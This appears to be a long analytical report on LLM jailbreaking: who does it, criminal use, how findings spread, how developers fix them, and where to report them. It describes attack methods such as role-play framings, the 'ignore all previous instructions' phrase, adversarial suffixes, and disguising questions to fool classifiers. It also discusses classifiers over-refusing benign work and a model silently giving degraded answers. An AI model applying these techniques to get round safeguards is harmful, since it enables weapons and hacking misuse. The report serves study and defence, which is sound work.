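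Fiction is a common source of conflict between users and safeguards. One of Grosse and Ebert's respondents had a request refused over a gory scene in a book. In the 2023 collection, most jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts for games and stories, since both ask the model to play a character. Two of the eleven large families appeared only on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. One asked for answers in narrative form, and the other declared the conversation exempt from the usual rules. In one test of this second family, ChatGPT refused to answer a question about campaign emails, saying its only purpose was to satisfy men's desires. Sexual content probably makes up a larger share of everyday jailbreaking than of the research, which focuses on weapons and hacking, but none of these studies measured it.

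People also use the same tricks against chatbots that somebody else has deployed. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes social media users who suspect that an account spreading propaganda is really a language model. They reply with an instruction meant to override the operator's, and if the account obeys, they know it is a bot. The paper presents this as a form of peace-building. Because the target is whoever runs the bot, the practice is closer to prompt injection than most jailbreaking is.

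Safety researchers and paid testers do much the same work as hobbyists, but under agreed rules, and they are often the same people. Anthropic invited 405 people to a two-month test of its early classifiers. Most said they had attacked language models before, and the group ranged from newcomers and part-time hobbyists to full-time bounty hunters. Professional red teams also learn from amateurs. One professional told Inie and colleagues that the team had started a new project by copying what Twitter users were doing. The main practical difference is whether the finding is published. Paid programmes usually require secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers choose to publish on X instead.

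### Criminal use

Criminals have been interested in jailbreaks since ChatGPT came out, but there is less evidence that they have gained much. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed 3,203 of them closely.

Until late 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI" products, supposedly chatbots with no safeguards, retrained for crime. Forum users asked for free access far more often than they reported success. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it ran on a small, freely available model, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Interest then shifted to jailbreaking, but from late 2024 forum users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually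 lasted between a few days and a week. Some moved to models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working, but these were slower and generally much worse.

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that jailbroken chatbots had helped beginners become capable hackers. Skilled users did benefit from AI, mostly in ordinary programming that required no jailbreak. Criminals with a working method might keep it to themselves, but the researchers argue that sellers on the forums they studied compete for customers and reputation, so real gains should have produced more boasting. This argument is reasonable for the forums, but it doesn't extend to organised crime groups or governments, which the study leaves out. Most of the threads the researchers read closely also predate 2026, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

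*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more serious seller, a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim, based on findings by the security company Cato Networks. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. On June 21, Trim released a commercial tool that scans websites for weaknesses, using jailbroken Claude to assess the most critical flaws and a Chinese model, GLM-5, to write reports on how to exploit them. Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude for $4 from a reseller on the messaging app Telegram, and offered free keys to the first 50 testers.

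The speed is striking, but the advertised performance is the seller's claim. Mascellino mentions no victims. The tool also includes 14 conventional scanning programs, which can find many weaknesses without a chatbot. The Claude model in question was Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, so the case doesn't show that Trim got past Anthropic's strictest safeguards. Trim also said that the tool's instructions drew on a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Cato considers such leaks useful because attackers can work around each clause, but the advantage is limited when Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway. Trim does seem to have packaged a jailbreak so that customers don't need to understand it. If such products work, the skill needed to find a jailbreak will be less of a barrier than the forum study suggests.

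Terrorist use is more alarming and harder to assess. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has been training members to jailbreak chatbots for help troubleshooting weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members also said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. If the reports are accurate, they establish intent and some organised effort, but not that the chatbots' advice was any good or that the group couldn't have found it elsewhere.

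### How a finding goes viral

The best time to publish a jailbreak is the day a new model comes out, because journalists are already writing about the model, its developer has usually just praised its safety, and the first person to break it gets the credit. Inie and colleagues noticed in the early ChatGPT period that people publicly demonstrated failures within hours of each big company's release. People looking for jailbreaks can start by trying techniques that worked on older models.

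The pseudonymous hacker Pliny the Liberator posts claimed jailbreaks of new models to a large following on X, runs a Discord community for others who jailbreak models as a hobby, and keeps a collection of prompts on GitHub. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* includes Pliny alongside executives and scientists. Most people who find jailbreaks have a far smaller audience, so the same discovery by one of them may go unnoticed.

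A viral finding normally begins with screenshots on X that show a forbidden answer, sometimes with the prompt. If the prompt is public, other users try it, alter it and copy it to Reddit, Discord and GitHub. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website for ranking such prompts that ran from early 2023 to 2024 and let users vote on whether each one worked. In the 2023 data, prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. If the finder posts only screenshots, other users can repeat the claim that somebody has jailbroken the model, but they have no prompt to copy.

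News sites then report the claim and ask the developer for comment. The developer may announce a fix or deny that the finding counts, as Anthropic did with Pliny's Fable 5 screenshots. By this point a published prompt may be nearly useless, because developers read the same posts as everyone else. Inie and colleagues mention that companies came to use the collections of a few prolific users as a resource.

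Publicity therefore shortens the time a jailbreak works, and the people who find jailbreaks know this. Shen and colleagues followed one family of prompts that took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and found that its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. Finders who want recognition have a reason to post at once, but those who want to keep using a jailbreak can do so for longer by staying quiet. The famous cases are therefore a skewed sample that probably underrepresents criminals and overrepresents people who enjoy an audience. Even Pliny decided to withhold a technique in July 2026.

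### Why screenshots prove little

Anyone can fake a screenshot by editing the text of a web page before capturing it. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* reproduces a widely circulated image in which an account with a Russian flag, apparently spreading misinformation about the war in Ukraine, responds to a user's instruction and reveals itself as a bot. Nobody has verified the image.

A genuine screenshot can also mislead. It usually shows one exchange from a longer conversation, so readers can't tell whether the user had earlier supplied the information the chatbot appears to reveal. It may not show which version of the model answered, or whether the user reached it through the public product or through a developer interface with fewer safeguards. It also leaves out failed attempts, so a prompt that works once in 200 tries looks the same as one that works every time.

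The answer itself may also be worthless. Models invent plausible details, as they probably did when users asked DAN for current news, and most readers can't tell a working chemical procedure from a convincing imitation. Even a correct answer may contain nothing that isn't already in a textbook. Judging a claimed jailbreak properly requires the full conversation, repeated trials on the released product and an expert who can compare the answer with what is already available.

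A responsible finder can't post all the evidence for a jailbreak, because the parts of real screenshots that would prove it could also help someone build a weapon. Finders often black those parts out, so outsiders have to decide whether to believe the finder, who may want attention, or the company, which has a product to protect.

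## What do developers do once they know of a jailbreak?

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can change the model, the safety classifiers, the product or the text that surrounds the model. The fastest changes take minutes but stop little beyond the reported prompt, and the slowest have to wait for the next model. Developers rarely publish how long a fix took, so most of the times below are estimates.

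| Fix | What it stops | Time | Cost to ordinary users | How a variant survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block a known string | The published prompt and exact copies | Minutes to hours | Almost none | New wording, typos or an encoding |
| Edit the system prompt | Behaviour the model can avoid when told to | Hours | Some refusals on nearby topics | The user's text outweighs the instruction |
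| Limit the product | Attacks that need a particular feature or model | Hours to days | A lost feature or a weaker answer | Another route to the same model |
| Ban accounts | One person's continued use | Minutes, once someone notices | Severe for anyone banned by mistake | A new or resold account |
| Retrain a safety classifier | Similar attacks, including some new ones | Days to weeks | More harmless requests blocked | Text whose meaning the classifier misses |
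| Retrain the model | Gaps in its refusals | Weeks to months | More refusals, and possible changes elsewhere | A kind of input the training didn't cover |
| Remove knowledge from the training data | Answers the model can no longer work out | Months, usually with the next model | Less help with legitimate work | The user supplies the missing facts |

### Quick fixes

Blocking a string means rejecting any request that contains a known piece of text. This hardly affects ordinary users, who wouldn't type a long jailbreak prompt by accident. But attackers can easily get past the block by rewording the prompt, and typos were enough in the tests on ChatGPT's November 2023 update.

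Editing the system prompt has a broader effect. A developer might add a sentence telling the model not to play characters who have no rules, which then applies to every new conversation. The user's messages still influence the model, so a more insistent prompt may override the instruction. A broadly worded instruction also gets in the way of novelists who want an unpleasant character.

Limits on the product can be more reliable because they remove something the attack needs. Some jailbreaks depend on writing the first words of the chatbot's answer for it. According to Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes, users couldn't do this in the Claude.ai chat window, but software developers could through the developer interface.

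A company can also pass risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5. The user gets a worse answer instead of a refusal. A jailbreak may still work on the weaker model, but the attacker gets only that model's abilities. Users dislike these limits more when the company hides them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. After a backlash, Anthropic began openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8. The most drastic limit is to withdraw the model, which Anthropic did with Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026, after a US government order.

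Banning an account stops the person using it, but the jailbreak still works. Bans work best against misuse that takes many sessions, because the developer has time to notice a pattern. They work badly when replacement accounts are cheap. Trim, the Russian-speaking seller of a hacking tool, claimed to have paid a reseller $4 for access to Claude.

### The 2023 suffix attack

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) made the weakness of blocking strings obvious by describing a program that wrote jailbreaks automatically. The program added a string of apparently meaningless characters to the end of a forbidden request, then changed the string one token at a time, keeping the changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

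The researchers developed the strings on small open models, where they could calculate which changes would help. They then tried the strings on commercial chatbots whose workings they couldn't see. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, and 2.1% of the time on Claude. The flaw was transferable, meaning that strings developed on one company's model also worked on others. One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's output, which may explain why the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models.

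Zou and colleagues shared early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. One of them, Zico Kolter, later said the companies had time to block the exact attacks in the paper but not "to block adversarial attacks more generally", Fast Company reported. Kolter gave a journalist new strings that still worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these." Banning known strings doesn't stop the attack because a program can generate new ones.

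Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where Kolter worked, said it was unclear whether developers could fully patch this behaviour. They were thinking of image recognition, where the best defences against similar attacks were slow, made the systems less accurate, and covered only a narrow range of attacks. Almost nobody used them. They suggested looking for alternatives to repairing a model that can already produce harmful text.

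### Blocking a whole class from a few examples

A year later there was much better evidence for repair. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) simulated a developer who had seen only one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They gave each example to a language model, which wrote up to 1,000 imitations asking for different harmful things, a step they call proliferation. They used the examples and imitations to build five kinds of defence, and tested each defence on attacks that had not been used to build it.

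The best defence was a retrained input classifier. It reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models. For altered versions of each attack, such as requests in a different cipher from the one used in training, the reduction was 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose only slightly.

Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets of tests. With the full set of imitations, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

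The simpler defences generalised less well. One used automatically written text patterns, a more flexible version of blocking a string. After one example of each attack, these patterns cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the classifier did. Another defence added a protective instruction to the user's prompt, somewhat like editing the system prompt. It did better than the patterns and the classifier when none of them had imitations to learn from, but it hardly improved when the researchers supplied them.

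So a developer doesn't have to see every phrasing to block most of them. But the experiment was easier for the defender than real life would be. The researchers had prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would try the new classifier, see what it blocked and adjust. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find ways around it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the chatbot had answered. They measured how few examples a fix needs, but not how long a company takes to test and release one.

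A fast fix also helps less against some harms than others. The developer may fix the jailbreak partway through an attack that takes weeks of help, but even a fix the next morning is too late if one answer is enough to cause serious damage. Peng and colleagues therefore don't recommend relying on rapid response alone against such immediate harms.

### Constitutional Classifiers

With its classifiers, Anthropic can use the same idea in a product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the classifiers should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every item. Software paraphrases and translates these examples, and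 rewrites some of them using known jailbreak techniques. The classifiers learn from the resulting examples. To cover a new danger, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

The prototype that survived the two-month test with 183 active participants was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The drop in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% came from Anthropic's next version, which guarded against chemical weapons. That version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The refusal increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. It was larger for questions about chemistry.

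Members of the public also got past the first generation. In February 2025, Anthropic invited people to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions from 339 participants in one week. Four teams won prizes, and one of them used a universal jailbreak to get answers to all eight questions.

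In June 2026, Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the suffix attacks of 2023. The 2025 paper lists those attacks among the ones that the output classifier mitigates. This makes sense because the classifier scores the answer, which looks just as harmful no matter what characters the attacker added to the request.

Attackers responded by disguising the question or the answer. In some attacks they scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking document and had the model put it back together. In others they had the model use innocent code words for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the attacks worried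 Anthropic's researchers, since somebody will probably find a disguise that weakens the model less.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how the company dealt with this. First, it replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but took 50% more compute. Next, it added a smaller classifier in front, which passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. Finally, it replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no extra compute, and its mistakes overlap less with those of the exchange classifier, so combining the two works better than either alone.

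The table compares the designs. A "high-risk flaw" here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as good as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the first generation | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation, retrained | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
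| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing cost is large. Anthropic estimates that the final design would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The other improvements are less clear than the company's summary suggests. The final design's refusal rate was 0.05%, which the summary presents as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but a retrained version of the old design already had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

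The evidence on robustness is thin because testers found so few flaws. If the final design were no better than the first generation, the expected number of high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts would be about 3.7, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final design is therefore probably more robust than the first generation, but there are too few flaws to determine whether it is more robust than the two classifiers in sequence. No bounty participants found a universal jailbreak of that earlier design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

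### Why a good classifier blocks so many harmless requests

Refusal rates of a fraction of a percent sound negligible, but popular chatbots handle an enormous number of requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 990 harmful requests and misses 10. It also blocks 0.5% of the 9,999,000 harmless requests, which is about 50,000. The share of blocked requests that are actually harmful is

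$$\frac{990}{990 + 49{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

About 98% of the people who see a refusal have done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct refusals. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would still block about 5,000 of them, five for every harmful request it caught.

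The developer could set the classifier to block anything slightly suspicious. Suppose this catches nine of the ten missed requests but raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. The classifier would then stop nine more harmful requests but also block about 150,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the nine requests concern a biological weapon, but not if they concern rude poems.

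The ten misses may also be worse than they look. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets through can reuse and share it, so a classifier that caught 99% of past attacks can catch far fewer the next week. A false positive usually delays a harmless user only briefly, though someone who works in a blocked field may run into false positives all day.

Using two stages eases the tradeoff. The final design in Constitutional Classifiers++ sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which would be 550,000 requests in the invented example. Most of those users would notice nothing, because the first stage only flags requests for a closer check.

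### Fable 5's safety margin and the June 2026 fix

Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 is a deliberate choice to accept more false positives. The company sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories, which Anthropic published after the model returned to service in July 2026:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. Fable 5's classifiers should block all of these.
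- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in, are part of many security professionals' jobs. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has a better way to confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of these but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
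- Benign uses include debugging, secure coding and installing updates. Anthropic doesn't mean to block these, but the margin catches some of them.

If a jailbreak gets Fable 5 to do something in the third category, the attacker has got past a classifier but gained little. The margin also gives Anthropic time to fix the flaw before someone extends the technique to the first two categories. The drawback for users is that the safeguards trigger on more requests. At launch, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because one session can include many requests and the launch safeguards covered more topics.

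The Amazon researchers' technique, reported in June, got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's tests found that older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same tasks, so the company considered the finding minor and within the margin. It still trained a new classifier against the technique, which it announced on June 30, 18 days after the government order.

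Anthropic says this classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, but that figure covers only the reported technique. A figure for variants would be more informative, since Peng and colleagues' best classifier did better on familiar attacks than on altered ones. The extra false positives include debugging requests, which are in the fourth category, so the fix made Fable 5 worse at work that Anthropic wants to allow, though the company didn't say how much worse.

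Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had argued that this would happen. In a passage Willison quotes, she said the prompts were defensive requests, and that the capability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". The rise in false positives fits her argument. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws, so blocking does little to hinder either defenders or attackers.

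Anthropic later loosened its biology safeguards, which had blocked almost everything at launch. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked dangerous material. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results or school biology now mostly go through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. The company says getting the classifier right before launch would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

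### Retraining the model or removing what it knows

A developer can instead add the jailbreak to the model's training, so that the model learns to refuse it. This protects the model even where no classifier runs. But it is slower, because the developer has to check that the new training hasn't made the model worse at something else. It also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model.

Refusal training alone made little difference in one of Anthropic's early comparisons, which ran a sample of prompts from the company's two-month test on several versions of the system. A model without refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and a model with it to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unguarded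 model gave a poor answer. The comparison dates from early 2025, and OpenAI's more recent figures for Astra suggest that training the model can help much more.

Representation rerouting, a more ambitious form of retraining, disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers. It substantially improved robustness in its developers' tests, but Peng and colleagues report that people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

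The slowest fix is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant material from the training data. This normally has to wait for the next model, since the current one has already learned from that material.

Hacking is hard to filter out because much of it is probably ordinary programming used for a different purpose, and no developer wants to remove programming. Filtering may work better for subjects that depend on specific facts, such as the steps for making a particular toxin, although a user could paste some of those facts into the conversation.

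This fix is most useful to a company that publishes its model's weights, because people who download them can remove the other safeguards. Restoring missing knowledge is harder, since they would have to collect suitable material and train the model on it.

### Do fixes last?

The most direct evidence comes from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme that tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on every new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from showing that old attacks still work. Its test of Fable 5 ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is a minimum.

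The downward trend is probably real, since 0DIN has no obvious reason to exaggerate Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic may not have repaired each flaw. If the 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 were mostly among the 130 that had worked on Opus 4.7, then about 70% of the 130 still worked on the next release. The steep drop came with Fable 5, when Anthropic also made its safety margin much larger. Some old jailbreaks may have failed only because the classifiers were blocking nearly everything on certain topics, and those could work again as Anthropic narrows the margin.

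As new attacks appear, developers often change their models without reporting it, and *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting* (2025) argues that this makes earlier results nearly impossible to reproduce. If a published jailbreak stops working, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has blocked one string, retrained a classifier or replaced the model.

A new model can also lose protection that the old one had. A separate classifier can often protect the next model with little change, but a probe reads the internal numbers of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model. The new model keeps the refusals that the old one learned only if the developer includes the same attacks in its training.

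## Where can a finder report a jailbreak, and what happens to the report?

An outsider who finds a jailbreak often has no obvious place to report it. Suppose a student finds a way of phrasing questions that gets detailed answers about dangerous viruses from the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok). OpenAI and Anthropic might pay for the finding, but only if the student applies to a private programme and signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep it secret. The other three companies exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties. If the phrasing got help with hacking instead, Anthropic would accept the report without an NDA but wouldn't pay for it.

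Even these options are recent. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was just starting to test one through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies.

### The main channels in 2026

The terms below date from between January and August 2026.

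| Channel | Jailbreaks it covers | Who can use it | Payment | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal ones in biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA on all findings |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | None, with possible exceptions | The public | For other safety flaws | Exceptions need a clear path to harm and a clear fix |
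| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal ones in biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic public form | Universal ones in biology | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Hacking-related ones in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; finder and company agree when to publish |
| Anthropic safety email | Any | Anyone | None mentioned | Enough detail to reproduce the problem |
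| Google feedback buttons | Individual bad answers | Any user | None | No acknowledgement or tracking |
| SpaceXAI safety email | Any | Anyone | None mentioned | Separate from the company's bounty |
| Meta bug bounty | None | Security researchers | For other flaws | No separate jailbreak programme |

The information on Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Anthropic's cyber programme comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and the rest from the companies' own terms.

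Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal biological jailbreaks, and OpenAI had a separate form for model safety problems in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that a finder outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to weapons of mass destruction is therefore a little too strong. But a form is useful to the finder only if somebody reads the report and replies.

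Anthropic comes closest to promising a reply. In its May 2026 security policy, it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, keep finders informed and credit them if they wish. But it excludes jailbreaks from the security bounty and asks people to email them to a different address, so it is unclear whether the three-day promise applies to jailbreak reports. OpenAI gave no reply time when it announced its biology and safety bounties.

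OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that ordinary security programmes tend to miss, such as prompt injection that takes over a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though the company may make an exception for a flaw with a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation condition rules out most jailbreaks. In 2024, OpenAI had excluded model safety problems from its security bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

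### The biology bounties

To join OpenAI's biology programme, a finder submits a name, affiliation and summary of experience, then signs an NDA if accepted. The programme ran in short rounds until July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

In the spring round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required the finder to write one prompt that got answers to all five of the company's biology questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. The prompt had to work in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Only the first person to succeed would get the full $25,000. OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award for a prompt that got four answers, or for a method that needed different wording for each question.

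Anthropic runs a similar programme continuously, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Accepted participants get a set of forbidden questions, free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the current classifiers, and explicit permission to attack it. Anthropic pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate, and it alone decides what counts as substantially harmful.

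Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed, or to describe the classifiers or models they tested. Anthropic, however, may indefinitely store, share and publish the data they submit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement, which covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

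Some secrecy is justified because a working prompt for biological weapons could help an attacker immediately, and the answers may be dangerous even after the company blocks the prompt. But this doesn't explain why a participant can't say, after a fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and the company took two months to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public, and the terms support their view on this point.

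The student's finding also works on other companies' chatbots, and it isn't clear whether someone who has signed one of these NDAs is allowed to warn those companies. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* includes a request that people who find a flaw in several AI services report it to each of them, and Anthropic promises in its HackerOne terms never to restrict such reports.

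Some potential testers stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were largely critical of OpenAI's spring round. Users complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their submission. One wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. We can't tell from these comments how many skilled people declined to apply.

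A universal biology jailbreak pays more than most critical security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical security flaw in ChatGPT normally earns a base award of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The programmes differ more in coverage, since OpenAI's security programme covers many kinds of flaw, while the biology programme pays for success at one predefined challenge.

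### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks after the US government order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. They consider the programme much more open than the usual arrangement and would like a similar one for biology.

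They attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The timing is consistent with this, because the company needed to show the government that it had a credible process. But security researchers have long published flaws so that defenders can protect themselves, and Anthropic endorses that tradition in its account of the Fable 5 safeguards. Publishing a recipe for a pathogen would help defenders much less. That difference could justify stricter secrecy about biological prompts and answers, though not about the existence of a flaw.

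The open programme also covers only one model and one field. Anthropic treats fraud, scams and automated CAPTCHA solving as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, so somebody who gets Fable 5 to write convincing scam messages would probably have to report it to the general email address.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

The large chatbot companies are a small part of the industry. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists. They looked for disclosure policies on each company's website, on the main bug bounty platforms and in the standard file where websites publish security contacts. They read the 168 policies they found and recorded which AI flaws each accepted or excluded. They also used archived web pages to trace changes in the policies of the 48 companies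 that mentioned AI flaws.

They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%, and only 18% had a policy that explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. The situation is better for someone reporting a chatbot jailbreak than these averages suggest. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws or products. Among companies that sell data science platforms, 68% had no channel, but their products are often harder for an outside attacker to reach.

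Having a channel doesn't mean that a company accepts jailbreaks. The table shows how many policies explicitly included or excluded each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user isn't authorised to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Unintended disclosure of information | 7 | 2 |
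| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues' 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaking is therefore based on just 11 policies. Most companies in the sample didn't mention jailbreaks, and some of them might accept a report anyway. The study also ended in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. Still, the table shows fairly clearly that companies generally accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property, and are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model writes.

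The categories also overlap. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write malware is also a case of harmful output, which companies accept more often. Piao and colleagues observe that a flaw is more likely to be accepted when the policy defines it by the security rule it breaks than by a popular label such as "jailbreak". A finder might therefore improve a report's chances by describing the damage an attacker could do, though this won't help with programs that exclude both categories, such as Anthropic's security bounty.

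Companies whose policies mentioned AI tended to give more information. About 65% of them committed to some kind of response time, compared with 31% of the others. Most companies with public rewards for AI flaws priced them like any other flaw. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents in a public database of AI failures. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of these incidents, yet few companies accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents embarrassing chatbot answers and underrepresents flaws that companies quietly fixed.

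### Reasons for excluding jailbreaks

The most common reasons that companies in the study gave for excluding AI flaws were that a flaw had no demonstrable security impact, that the behaviour was expected, and that nobody could reproduce it consistently. Inconsistent reproduction is a real difficulty, but it doesn't justify excluding all jailbreaks, since a company can set a minimum success rate, as OpenAI does for prompt injection.

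Google has given the fullest explanation for excluding jailbreaks from a bounty. It started a dedicated bounty for AI flaws in October 2025 and left jailbreaks out, though it encouraged people to report them by other means. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google also argues that fixes need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because developers can block some classes of jailbreak quickly.

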